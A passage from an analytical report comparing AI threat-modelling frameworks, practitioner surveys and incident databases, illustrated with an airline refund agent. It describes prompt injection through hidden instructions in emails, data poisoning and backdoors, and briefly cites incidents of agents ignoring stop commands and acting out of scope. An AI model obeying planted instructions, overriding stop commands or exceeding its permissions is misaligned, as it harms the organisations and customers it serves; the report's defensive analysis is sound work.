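| OWASP lists | Short, testable lists of prominent risks | Risks outside each top ten; most of a system's life before and after use | Partly covered |
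| Cisco's framework | Attacks, supply chains and 25 types of harmful content in one scheme | Exact attack procedures, which change too fast to list | Covers false statements but not improper actions |

Most of the criticisms of AI 100-2, ATLAS and the OWASP lists in this table come from Chang and colleagues, whose framework competes with them. In their comparison, they give Cisco's framework a "yes" on all seven points and no rival a "yes" on more than one. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz also name a limitation for every framework they compare except their own.

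Cisco's treatment of hallucination shows how hard it is to fit accidents into a list of attacks. Chang and colleagues describe harmful content as output that is "not necessarily the result of adversarial attacks". Yet they list hallucination as a subtechnique under an objective, and define objectives as attackers' goals. An airline using the list would have to ask who wants its agent to misstate the rules. The framework also has no obvious entry for an improper refund that nobody sought, because it treats failures without an attacker as harmful content, which doesn't include payments.

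OWASP's 2025 list of language-model risks comes closer to covering failures that involve no attack. It has an entry for misinformation, which includes hallucination, and another for "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. Excessive agency is a design weakness, so the category applies whether an agent pays out because of a planted instruction or its own mistake. Categories based on design weaknesses can include failures without an attacker more naturally than categories named after attack techniques.

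ASTRIDE adds the category "AI agent-specific attacks" to STRIDE. Each of the original STRIDE categories corresponds to a property that a designer can protect, as spoofing does to authentication. The new category is defined by the type of target instead, so an analyst could file a hidden instruction there or under elevation of privilege. The category may remind people to look for prompt injection, but it gives them less help in choosing a defence.

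### How well STRIDE-AI and ASTRIDE have been tested

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried STRIDE-AI on one chatbot, which answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They sent it 50 hostile prompts three times each, and 80% of the attacks succeeded. After they stripped markup from the documents the chatbot retrieved and put tags around the emails, the success rate fell to 15%.

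This is evidence that the two defences helped that chatbot. Nobody analysed the same chatbot with plain STRIDE, so the study doesn't test whether STRIDE-AI finds threats that STRIDE misses. The main threat identified with STRIDE-AI, prompt injection, was already at the top of OWASP's list. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that relying on a single case study is a serious limitation.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's scoring can also understate risk. They multiply likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5, and call a score of 20 or more critical and a score of 5 or less low. Defences lowered the chatbot's score from 4 × 5 = 20 to 2 × 5 = 10, which is medium. But an attacker who succeeds 15% of the time has an 80% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. They also suggest a likelihood of 1 for poisoning a model's weights. This limits the score to 1 × 5 = 5, so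 an airline using it would rank a backdoor in its refund agent as a low risk however much money the airline could lose.

Bandara and colleagues automated the whole analysis. They trained image-reading models to find threats in system diagrams, using about 1,200 diagrams and annotations, all generated by software. Another language model combined the answers. Before training, one model found only prompt injection in an example system. Afterwards, it also found poisoned context and unsafe tool use.

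The team set aside a sixth of the diagrams, about 200, for testing, but does not report how many threats the models found, missed or made up. It reports signs of overfitting, where a model memorises its examples instead of learning a general skill. One model's loss was sometimes three times as high on diagrams outside the training set as on those in it. Bandara and colleagues nevertheless conclude that ASTRIDE "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification". Their examples show that the models learned to use the new category, but not that they identify threats more accurately.

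### The case for extending existing controls

Some security specialists think the search for new categories is mostly a distraction. They start from the premise that an AI system is software. This is true whether or not the model's weights resemble code that a person wrote, since the refund agent runs on servers, behind passwords, using libraries that need updates.

Their next premise, that most attacks reach AI systems through ordinary weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched libraries, is plausible but poorly supported. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, tell organisations to keep patching the libraries that AI systems use, but give no figures on how many attacks come that way. Incident records could help supply those figures, although they may undercount attacks on the model itself. Someone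 using a stolen password usually leaves a record of an unusual login, while a successful prompt injection in a refund email may look like an ordinary paid claim. Even if most attacks do exploit ordinary weaknesses, the rarer attacks on the model could still cause larger losses.

A stronger premise is that existing controls, such as the payment program's limit, reduce the damage whatever its cause. The objection is that these controls restrict what an agent does much better than what it tells people, and the problem in the Air Canada case was what a chatbot told a customer.

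The last premise is that a company with a small security team can add a few lines to a programme it already runs more easily than it can reconcile half a dozen new taxonomies. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Coalition Hacking Policy Council Comment on NIST Cyber AI Profile* reports that two industry groups support NIST's work on AI, and stresses that the work builds on a framework many organisations have already adopted. The smaller workload is a good reason to start with existing controls, but it doesn't affect whether those controls are sufficient.

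### NIST's profile as a test of the argument

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework lists 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve, such as keeping an inventory of software. Megas and colleagues add notes to these outcomes on securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. They give each outcome a priority from 1 to 3 in each area, and describe these priorities as subjective. Where AI raises no special considerations, they write "standard cybersecurity practices apply".

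That phrase is less common than one might expect from the case for extension. In the framework's section on safeguards, it appears in the notes on securing AI systems for only nine of the 22 outcomes. Many of the other 13 notes describe modest adjustments, such as giving each AI system its own traceable account and only the permissions it needs. An airline could make both of these adjustments for the refund agent with tools the airline probably already owns.

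Other notes describe larger departures from conventional software:

- *Retrieval.* An organisation can tightly control what a database query returns. An AI system that searches by meaning is harder to control. A query for one booking returns that booking, whereas a search for passages about bereavement might return another customer's medical letter.
- *Changes.* It may be impossible to predict how a small change will affect a model without making the change and testing the result.
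- *Recovery.* Restoring an earlier model may not help, because the earlier one may have the same weakness, and building one without it can be difficult.
- *Incidents.* Organisations need new categories for recording AI incidents, since the attack methods are new.

The draft is weakest on poisoned sources. Megas and colleagues write that the protections for stored data, such as encryption and backups, are the same as for other software, but these would also preserve the false forum posts. Elsewhere they recommend recording where training data came from and warn that data from outside the organisation adds uncertainty. Neither the record nor the warning would let the airline determine whether a forum post is true.

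The draft handles failures that occur without an attacker better than most of the attack catalogues do, because its framework lists outcomes an organisation should achieve. Under the outcome of identifying threats, Megas and colleagues include unexpected output when a model is given unfamiliar input. Some of the labels still fit such failures poorly. For instance, the draft lists gradual drift among new "attack vectors", although drift needs no attacker.

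Their main remedy for mistakes is to make sure users understand an AI system's limits and can recognise its errors. This is reasonable advice when the user is a trained clerk who checks the agent's work, but much less useful when the user is a grieving customer like Moffatt.

The draft by Megas and colleagues cites more than 20 numbered mitigations from ATLAS. So although Chang and colleagues at Cisco object that ATLAS doesn't prescribe controls, it does give organisations plenty of defensive material to choose from.

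All of this may change, because the document is a preliminary draft from December 2025. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026, held a workshop that month, and held three more working sessions in April and May. It reports that it received more than 1,400 comments and will follow up with a fuller draft. In November the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". SI stands for "Super Intelligence", but only the name appears to have changed, since the page describes the same three areas of work.

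*Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the need for a consistent AI taxonomy among the main themes, along with governance, AI attack surfaces and the profile's stability over time. NIST's earlier account of the workshop shows why stability is difficult. Participants asked for more examples involving agents and for detailed resources that smaller organisations could use, but they also asked NIST to avoid guidelines so specific that they would soon go out of date.

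NIST may be able to satisfy both requests by splitting the work. It is separately adapting its catalogue of detailed security controls to AI, with versions for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents and groups of agents. The airline would use the general profile to decide what to protect and the version for single agents to decide how to protect it.

### What security teams use today

Organisations already commonly extend their existing security practices to AI. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey by Zeltser and Sounil Yu in which over 300 security professionals explained how their organisations secure AI. These organisations most often used general-purpose tools and processes they already had, followed by features built into AI and cloud services, then controls they built themselves, and lastly products made specifically for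 AI security.

Teams have reasons other than effectiveness to use the tools they already own, including budgets, familiarity and pressure to launch quickly, so this isn't evidence that the existing tools are good enough. Zeltser's summary reports which controls organisations use, but not how many attacks those controls stopped. Common practice was also wrong about SQL injection for years.

The respondents' answers also suggest gaps. They were least likely to have dedicated controls for the software connecting a model to its tools, the data flowing through an agent as it works, and the credentials the agent uses. They most often named the last two as their greatest worry. General-purpose tools may still protect these parts, so the lack of a dedicated control doesn't prove that they are exposed. But the worry suggests that respondents don't fully trust their existing tools.

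SANS Institute (2026) announced that Zeltser and Yu were asking the community to take part in the survey, so the respondents were probably volunteers interested in the subject. Organisations outside the sample may have thought about AI security even less.

One respondent in eight said that their organisation hadn't established who was accountable for AI security decisions. These respondents were about twice as likely as those whose security chief was accountable to report no dedicated control for any part of their AI systems. The group was small, and the lack of an owner may be a symptom of general neglect. Still, a failure that STRIDE leaves out, such as an invented refund rule, could easily go unaddressed if the airline's security team, its customer service department and the model's supplier each assumed that another was dealing with it.

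### The case for new categories

People who want new threat categories start their argument with learned behaviour, which nobody can patch or examine line by line like a conventional program. Megas and colleagues largely concede this premise in their notes on changes and recovery, although they intend their profile to fit existing security programmes.

The second premise, that language models mix data with instructions, holds for current models and is why the National Cyber Security Centre doubts that prompt injection can be fully fixed. But designs such as CaMeL and FIDES separate data from instructions outside the model, using ideas about trust and information flow that Biba and others developed in the 1970s.

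From these premises, supporters conclude that AI needs both new categories and new controls, but these are separate needs. A category helps an analyst notice a failure, and a control prevents it or limits the harm. A hidden instruction in an email is a new enough threat that many designers will miss it unless a category reminds them to look for it, yet one defence against it, limiting the agent's permissions, is old. A backdoor fits tolerably well under the existing category of "tampering", but the conventional controls against tampering can't find it in a correctly signed file, so the airline or its supplier needs new methods such as backdoor scanners.

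The argument for new categories is therefore strongest for failures that the old list wouldn't lead analysts to consider, such as an invented rule or an unprompted breach. The argument for new controls has to be made separately for each failure. A company that already uses STRIDE can keep it and close the gap in categories by also asking, for every process that contains a model, what would happen if the model were wrong with nobody attacking it, and who would notice. For the refund agent, asking this would lead analysts directly to the false promise and the improper payment.

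## How security practitioners rank the risks

An airline with a small security team can't prepare equally for every way its refund agent might fail, so it may want to know which risks other organisations worry about most. Two published surveys asked about this in different ways. In one, 10% of respondents named data poisoning as their top concern, and in the other, 52% put it among their top five. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the same people could have given both answers.

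### What the surveys asked

The low figure comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes security for cloud services and AI. It collected 300 online responses from IT and security professionals in summer 2025. Google paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, and the alliance analysed the answers. Its report, *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025), gives 52% for data exposure, 16% for regulatory compliance, 12% for model integrity compromise and 10% for data poisoning.

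The high figure comes from the consulting firm PwC, whose research arm surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries from May to July 2026. PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026) reports which "AI-enabled attacks" security and risk leaders felt least prepared for. Only some of the leaders answered this question, and the percentages show how many put each attack in their top five (Markovic, *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*, 2026).

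O'Reilly, a publisher and training company, surveyed 209 security professionals in September 2026. *The State of AI Security* (Loukides, 2026) presents the findings, and *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026) reports the main figures. Data leaking through commercial AI tools and staff trusting unchecked AI output were each a top concern for 49% of respondents, while only 11% chose prompt injection.

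Microsoft's *Accelerate AI transformation with strong security* describes a June 2024 survey of 402 people who make IT and data security decisions at companies with at least 1,000 employees. Microsoft listed concerns separately for companies that use generative AI and companies that develop their own applications. The security company Darktrace surveyed more than 1,500 IT security leaders in 14 countries for *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

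In April and May 2026, the research firm IANS and the recruiters Artico Search surveyed 113 chief information security officers (CISOs). Lagonsin (2026), in *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes*, reports how they scored their overall AI risk. The published results don't rank individual risks.

| Survey | Date and respondents | Sponsor | What it asked about | Answer format | Results |
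|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Summer 2025; 300 IT and security professionals | Google | Top AI security concern | Probably one answer | Data exposure 52%, regulatory compliance 16%, model integrity compromise 12%, data poisoning 10% |
| PwC | May–July 2026; some of 3,934 leaders | PwC | AI-enabled attacks they were "least prepared to address" | Top five | Botnets 53%, adversarial attacks 52%, data poisoning 52% |
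| O'Reilly, reported by Markovic | September 2026; 209 security professionals | O'Reilly | Top concerns | Several answers | Data leakage 49%, unchecked output 49%, AI-generated phishing about 25%, prompt injection 11% |
| Microsoft, developers' list | June 2024; drawn from 402 decision-makers | Microsoft | Top concerns | Several answers, nearly five each | Data leaks 60%, breaking regulations 42%, hallucination 36%, malicious models 32%, data poisoning 23%, prompt attacks 22% |
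| Darktrace | 2026 report; over 1,500 security leaders | Darktrace | Top concerns about using AI | Several answers, about three each | Data exposure 61%, model integrity (including poisoning) 34%, unapproved AI tools 19% |
| IANS, reported by Lagonsin | April–May 2026; 113 CISOs | IANS and Artico Search | Current AI risk | Score out of 10 | 3.7 with a mature AI security programme, 7.8 with an immature one |

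The 15 percentages in Microsoft's list for developers add up to 469%, or nearly five answers per person. The alliance's four percentages add up to 90%, which fits a question that allowed one answer. Google Cloud's *The State of AI Security & Governance* (2025) also calls data exposure the "primary security risk" for 52% of organisations.

Security Boulevard's *CSA Study* (2025) gives different figures from the same survey, with data exposure at 53% and regulatory compliance at 50%. Those add up to more than 100%, so they can't come from a single-answer question. It's unlikely that people could choose several risks and the alliance's press release counted only first choices, because counting the other choices would then have raised regulatory compliance from 16% to 50% and data exposure by only one point. The figures more likely come from two different questions, or one set is wrong. The 10%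 for data poisoning is probably a single-choice result.

### How a third choice can score 0% or 100%

Suppose 100 airline security managers each rank eight risks. Their top choices are:

- 55 managers put data exposure first, regulatory fines second and data poisoning third.
- 35 put regulatory fines first, data exposure second and data poisoning third.
- 10 put model theft first, data exposure second, data poisoning third and regulatory fines fourth.

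The first 90 managers all put model theft last. A researcher could ask the managers to name their biggest concern or their top five.

| Risk | Share naming it as their biggest concern | Share naming it in their top five |
|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | 55% | 100% |
| Regulatory fines | 35% | 100% |
| Model theft | 10% | 10% |
| Data poisoning | 0% | 100% |

Data poisoning scores 0% on the first question and 100% on the second, even though the respondents' views are the same. Model theft ranks above data poisoning on the first question but far below it on the second. The first question would be more useful to an airline that could fix only one problem, and the second to an airline that wanted to know which risks its peers take seriously. However, a top-five list doesn't show whether a risk alarms people or only mildly bothers them.

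Everybody's first choice is also in their top five, so at least as many people put a risk in their top five as put it first. If 10% of a group put data poisoning first, 52% could easily have it in their top five.

High scores are also easier to get when people choose five answers from a short list. If everybody picked five of ten items at random, each item would score about 50%. PwC's list was probably a little longer. The top three attacks scored 53%, 52% and 52%, and the next, adaptive malware, scored 47% (PwC, 2026). Ten items could therefore total at most 486%, but the scores must total 500% if every respondent named five attacks. That implies a list of at least 11 items, with an average score of about 45% or less. Data poisoning scored above average, but "more than half" is a less striking result than it sounds.

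Questions that let people rate each risk separately can hide which risks worry them most, because respondents can call every risk significant without choosing between them. *The AI Security & Governance Report*, a 2024 survey by the software vendor Immuta, found that 50% to 55% of respondents called each of five quite different threats significant, including attackers manipulating models and employees using unapproved tools.

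Ratings also depend on what level of concern the researcher counts. Darktrace reports that 92% of security leaders were "concerned" about AI agents, while 44% were "extremely or very concerned" about third-party language models. The 92% probably includes people who were only slightly concerned, so the two figures don't show that agents worry people twice as much. Darktrace's labels also seem inconsistent. In each of five industries, it reports that between 71% and 87% were "extremely or very concerned" about third-party tools, far above the overall 44%. Adding the people who were "moderately" concerned raises the overall figure to 76%, which would fit the industry figures much better.

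### Why data poisoning looks minor in one survey and major in another

The number of answers each respondent gave explains part of the gap between 10% and 52%, but probably not all of it. Microsoft's respondents also gave nearly five answers each, and only 23% of those at companies developing AI applications chose data poisoning. That was below the 31% average for the 15 items on Microsoft's list, whereas data poisoning was above average in PwC's survey.

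The surveys differed partly in the options they offered. PwC's question listed only attacks, so respondents couldn't choose an accidental leak or a regulatory fine. The other surveys offered both alongside data poisoning, and data exposure alone drew about half the answers in the alliance's survey. If PwC had listed "an employee pastes customer records into a chatbot", some respondents would probably have chosen it instead of data poisoning.

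Splitting or combining items can also change the ranking. Microsoft's list for companies that use AI has separate items for leaks of sensitive data (63%), employees seeing data they shouldn't (60%) and misuse of personal data (55%), so somebody who worries mainly about data exposure could choose all three. Darktrace combined poisoning and adversarial attacks on models into one "model integrity" item, which scored 34%. The alliance listed model integrity compromise and data poisoning separately, at 12% and 10%. If each person gave one answer, combining these items would give 22%, moving attacks on models from the bottom of the published list to second place, ahead of regulatory compliance at 16%.

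PwC's heading, "AI-enabled attacks", may also have affected the answers because it covers two different kinds of attack. Criminals use AI to direct botnets, whereas data poisoning targets an AI system and doesn't require the attacker to use AI. Respondents may therefore have had very different situations in mind.

Opinions could also have changed. Souly and colleagues published their finding about 250 poisoned documents between the alliance's survey and PwC's, and that finding may have made some leaders more worried about poisoning. The surveys can't show whether it did, because their questions and respondents also differed. A fair test would give similar people the same list in both formats.

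The surveys agree much more closely about data exposure. It ranked first or joint first in the alliance, O'Reilly, Microsoft and Darktrace surveys, which had different sponsors and formats, so the result is probably real. It means that the most common worry about AI is a conventional confidentiality problem. None of the refund agent's four characteristic failures (a poisoned source, a corrupted model, an invented rule and a known rule not followed) necessarily exposes data.

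### Concern, preparedness and experience

PwC asked respondents what they were least prepared for, which is different from what worried them most. Suppose an airline's biggest fear is a leak of customers' medical notes. It has encrypted the notes, restricted access and rehearsed its response, so it feels well prepared. It worries much less about poisoning, such as false forum posts in its model supplier's training data, but it has no way to check for them. The airline would rank the leak first if asked what worried it most, and poisoning first if asked what it was least prepared for.

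Questions about concern and preparedness seem to produce different lists. PwC's *Irish firms weigh up risks posed by AI* (2026) gives results from the previous edition of the survey, when PwC asked organisations which AI attacks concerned them most over the next 12 months. The top three were AI-powered malware (62%), AI-powered attacks on supply chains (56%) and impersonation using deepfakes (48%). None of these was in the top three a year later, when PwC asked about preparedness, though some of the change may come from new options on the list or from changes in the threats themselves.

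PwC asked security leaders "which of the following cyber threats is your organisation least prepared to address?", and half of them put attacks on AI systems in their top five. PwC's Irish branch reported this as 50% of respondents citing such attacks "as the top security threat". That wording replaces a lack of preparedness with the level of threat, and a place in the top five with first place, which makes the result sound much stronger.

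In O'Reilly's survey, 55% of respondents had encountered AI-generated phishing in the past year, more than any other AI-assisted attack, but only about a quarter called it a top concern. Loukides suspects that people have got used to phishing, because companies train staff to recognise it and filters catch much of it. This is plausible, and it would make the low level of concern fairly sensible, since a frequent attack that rarely succeeds can deserve less attention than a rare one that nobody would notice.

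Loukides thinks the 11% for prompt injection is too low, and cites research in which about one in 100 résumés contained hidden text meant to fool AI systems. If the same share of the airline's 50,000 refund requests contained hidden instructions, its agent would face about 500 attempts a year. But the 11% may be reasonable for the organisations in the survey. Prompt injection does limited damage to a company whose staff use chatbots mainly to summarise documents, and much more to one whose agent reads strangers' emails and can request payments, so the airline should rank the risk by what its own agent can do.

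In the IANS survey, CISOs with mature AI security programmes scored their present risk at 3.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.8 for those with immature programmes. Optimism about the next two years was more closely linked to the rest of the organisation. 80% of optimistic CISOs said that senior leaders had a fair or good understanding of AI risk, compared with 48% of pessimistic ones. For clear ownership of AI governance, the figures were 74% and 40%.

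The scores measure how exposed CISOs feel, so they don't establish that better security programmes more than halve the risk. CISOs have an obvious reason to think that a programme they run is working. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* reports that only 29% of organisations have tested the security of their AI systems, so some of the low risk scores may come from organisations that have never checked. Whether an organisation has run such a test is a better measure of preparedness than how prepared its leaders feel.

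### Surveys about "policy" mostly concern staff

Most survey questions about AI policy ask whether an organisation has rules for its employees or whether employees follow them, so they concern staff compliance rather than policy adherence.

The main worry about staff is *shadow AI*, employees' use of AI tools without their organisation's approval. Over half of O'Reilly's respondents said that co-workers at least occasionally put sensitive data into such tools. The quality of a policy seemed to matter more than whether one existed. Among respondents whose organisation had a comprehensive policy, 17% described shadow AI as widespread, compared with 35% where the policy was only basic. The figure for organisations with no policy was close to 35%.

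This is moderately good news for an airline considering detailed rules, but it doesn't prove that the rules cause the improvement. Organisations with comprehensive policies probably also spend more on approved tools, which gives staff less reason to use unapproved ones. Some respondents may have written the policy themselves and be reluctant to say that colleagues ignore it.

Organisations also seem overconfident about how much of their AI use they can see. *Purple Book Community and ArmorCode Survey Flags Shadow AI, AI-Generated Code Risks* (Security Boulevard, 2026) covers a survey of more than 650 senior security leaders in North America and Europe. In the survey, 90% said they had visibility into their organisation's use of AI, yet 59% had confirmed or suspected shadow AI, meaning unapproved AI tools. If both figures cover all respondents, at least 49% gave both answers. The answers are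 compatible if the organisation has found the unapproved tools and monitors them, but much less so if it only suspects they exist.

Even the share of organisations that have an AI policy depends on how the question is worded. An organisation with only a short memo about chatbots could truthfully say that it has rules for using AI but not that it has comprehensive governance policies. Darktrace found that 37% had a formal policy, down from 45% a year earlier. IANS found that 66% had a dedicated AI policy, and nearly three in four of O'Reilly's respondents said their organisation had rules for using AI. In the alliance's survey, only 26% had comprehensive AI governance policies.

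Some survey questions combine staff compliance with other problems. Netskope (2026), which sells tools for controlling how employees use cloud services, reports that 48% of respondents expect "shadow AI and over-permissive access" to trigger the next major AI breach. Shadow AI is employees' use of AI tools without approval, while over-permissive access is usually a mistake by whoever set up the system. The two need different remedies, so the combined figure doesn't help an airline choose between them.

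Microsoft's lists also mix the two, although more of their items can be separated. Among companies using AI, 38% chose "violations of regulations or code-of-conduct policies", which is mainly about people and the law. The item closest to policy adherence is in the developers' list, where 29% chose unintended actions by an AI system with excessive agency. Fewer chose data poisoning or prompt attacks.

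*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm EMA that comes closer to measuring experience of poor policy adherence. An airline still can't use the 65% figure to estimate how often agents break rules, because an enterprise that saw one harmless slip counts the same as one that sees several serious breaches a day. An agent can also act outside its intended scope without breaking any rule it was given, as the agents in AISI's hacking test did.

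The surveys also define hallucination risk differently. Microsoft asked about inaccurate output, and 43% of companies using AI chose it. O'Reilly's 49% figure is for concern about staff trusting output without checking it. A more accurate model would ease the first concern but might make the second worse, because people tend to check less when a tool is usually right. Microsoft had a separate item for overreliance on AI, which 27% of companies using AI chose. The difference between 27% and 49% may reflect two more years of experience with AI tools, or the wording. Security teams have reason to be wary of AI output, since WICPA's *Survey* (2026) notes that 63% of practitioners in the latest SANS survey reported significant shortcomings in AI used for threat detection and response.

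### Who pays for the surveys

Almost every organisation that paid for one of these surveys sells something a worried reader might buy. Steve Martano, a partner at the recruitment firm Artico Search, complains that "most AI risk data is based on vendor feedback". He presents the IANS survey as an exception because its answers come from CISOs, but most of the vendors also surveyed security professionals. Artico Search has an interest too, since the survey found that 41% of optimistic CISOs had fully staffed teams, compared with 9% of pessimistic ones, and that finding could encourage hiring.

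Sponsors can influence a survey without falsifying anything, because they decide which risks to list, how to group them and which results to publicise. Microsoft reports that 72% of respondents planned to buy a new dedicated product to secure AI, then recommends that readers adopt a comprehensive security product and offers to help. It gives less attention to the 64% who planned to use security products they already had. Respondents could choose both answers, so the 72% doesn't show that most companies had given up on their existing tools. The AI Security Decisions Report later found that existing tools were still the most widely used.

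Sponsors can also turn almost any ranking into a reason to buy, by presenting a high score for data poisoning as evidence that the industry needs protection or a low score as evidence that it is complacent. The alliance's release takes the second approach, describing the low scores for model integrity and data poisoning as a sign that organisations treat AI security as an extension of existing privacy work. That may be true, but the ranking alone can't show it, because respondents who understood data poisoning could still think that a data leak was more likely or would cost them more.

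Readers can allow for sponsorship by comparing surveys whose sponsors have different interests. This comparison supports ranking data exposure as a leading danger, but gives less support for shadow AI. Shadow AI came last, at 19%, in surveys by both Darktrace and Microsoft, which sell security products. It scored much higher in Netskope's survey, where the question combined it with excessive access.

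### What academic studies add

Academic researchers have less commercial interest in the results, but they usually study far fewer people. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises several earlier studies. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations and found that most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine learning systems. Boenisch and colleagues found low awareness of security and privacy threats among 72 practitioners, who prioritised making their systems work. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people and attributed such gaps to a lack of exposure to these attacks and the tools for studying them.

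Most of this work is now mainly of historical interest, because it describes a time before companies gave language models access to email and payments. But Bieringer and colleagues found that practitioners at small companies often mixed up attacks on machine learning with ordinary security problems, which still matters for interpreting newer surveys. If that confusion is still common, some people who tick "data poisoning" may mean an intruder who edits a database, and others may mean false posts on a travel forum. Those threats need different defences, but the survey percentage counts them together.

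Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals to see whether people with a background in security worry more about attacks on machine learning. They recruited the participants through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a message board for their university's alumni. For each kind of background, they used Fisher's exact test to calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing a link at least as strong as the one observed if background and concern were unrelated. Researchers conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a link.

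Kakkad and colleagues conclude that education (p = 0.017) and work experience (p = 0.035) in security are both linked to concern. They conclude that a machine learning background is not, with p-values of 0.056 and 0.101 for the same two measures. For privacy, education was linked to concern (p = 0.001), but work experience was not (p = 0.06).

Twelve people are too few to support those distinctions. If seven of them had studied security, and all seven were concerned about attacks but only one of the other five was, the p-value would be 0.01. If one of those seven changed their answer to "not concerned", it would rise to 0.07 and the link would no longer be significant. The difference between 0.035 for security and 0.056 for machine learning is therefore weak evidence that the two backgrounds have different effects.

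Testing six links also makes it more likely that at least one will have a low p-value by chance. A common correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.008. Only the result for privacy education passes. Even a strong link wouldn't show that training makes people worry, because people who already worry about attacks may be more likely to study security. The participants volunteered, and many probably did so because the subject interested them. Kakkad and colleagues describe part of their evidence as exploratory and acknowledge that the sample is small.

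Another of their questions also shows how the options affect the answer. They asked the eight participants who had worked with neural networks which type of attack on such networks seemed most plausible. Five chose poisoning the training data, two chose altering the model's input, and one chose reverse-engineering the model. Data poisoning came first on this single-choice question but last among the published results of the alliance's single-choice question. The list here contained only attacks on models, so participants couldn't choose data leaks or regulators.

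All 12 participants also assessed the STRIDE categories. They considered information disclosure and tampering the most critical threats to machine learning, and most were least concerned about denial of service and elevation of privilege. A hidden instruction in a refund email best fits elevation of privilege. An airline whose staff shared these priorities might check its data carefully but overlook what a customer's email could make the agent do.

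## How the rankings compare with recorded incidents

The rankings only loosely match recorded incidents. Security professionals most often rank data exposure first, but the incident databases contain few cases of it and far more cases of false output and of people using AI to cheat others. The mismatch arises partly because the rankings and the databases measure different things.

### What each record counts

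The AI Incident Database records "harms or near harms realized in the real world" by AI systems. Anyone can submit a case, and most entries rely on press or official reports. In late September 2026, its home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed entries numbered up to 1697.

The OECD runs a monitor that groups news articles into events. In late September it listed about 17,991 events, including hazards, which could have caused harm but didn't. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) removed hazards and duplicates from the monitor's data and combined it with the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC. The paper counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026.

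ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). The training organisation EC-Council gives a later count of 57 case studies. EC-Council also lists 170 techniques, the same number that CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* gives for the May 2026 release.

Vulnerability databases list flaws in products, so an entry shows that an attack is possible, not that anyone has carried it out. Breach reports cover organisations that know they have been breached. *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025) cites IBM's finding that incidents involving shadow AI accounted for 20% of breaches over a year. Another 11% of breached organisations weren't sure whether they had experienced such an incident. Muncaster concludes that they "probably did", but this doesn't follow from their being unsure.

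| Record | What it counts | Who supplies the cases | What it tends to miss | Latest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harms and near harms | Anyone, mostly from press reports | Losses that no journalist hears about | Entries up to number 1697 |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards | Software that groups news articles | Events outside the news | About 17,991 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacks, including researchers' tests | Security companies and researchers | Failures without an attacker | 57 case studies |
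| Vulnerability databases | Flaws in products | Researchers and software companies | Attacks, and faults in a model's behaviour | No incident total |
| Breach reports | Known breaches | Breached organisations | Breaches that nobody noticed | 20% involved shadow AI (2025) |

Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that the news-based records over-represent large, English-speaking companies. The records also depend on outsiders noticing a problem. The team could compare 1,901 incidents with the securities filings of a company involved, and the companies had reported fewer than 2% of these incidents in their filings. US rules require companies to disclose only the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so an airline that lost $50,000 through its refund agent might never disclose the loss.

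Incident totals don't measure how quickly harm is growing. Globaia, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. Many more people used AI over that period, and the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Editors' choices also affect the totals. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 148 entries that the database added from May to July 2026, up from 108 in the roundup for November to January. The newer batch includes a cluster from Kosovo because Atherton searched for older reports there. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as evidence of how often incidents occur.

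### Recorded cases by kind of failure

Comparing these records with practitioners' concerns requires sorting the cases by what failed. One workable rule is to consider only AI systems that write text or act through software, and to classify each case by the first thing that went wrong, whatever harm followed. The rule leaves out cases where the AI did what its user wanted, such as a deepfake scam, as well as vehicles, robots and face recognition. The table applies the rule to the titles of Incidents 1471 to 1592, the first 122 in the batch that Atherton describes.

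| First failure | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | 1 | Engineers allegedly processed Indian students' data with Google's Gemini |
| Poisoned or untrusted data | 3 | A message in Morse code reportedly led a trading bot to give away $200,000 in tokens |
| Compromised model | 0 | – |
| Harmful false output | 18 | A law firm reportedly filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated errors |
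| Rules not followed | 1 | An agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta director's emails despite commands to stop |
| None of these | 99 | Deepfake scams, robotaxi collisions, chatbots accused of encouraging violence |

The incident titles give little detail, many describe allegations, and another reader might classify a few borderline cases differently. But no plausible reclassification would bring the number of data exposure incidents close to the number of false output incidents.

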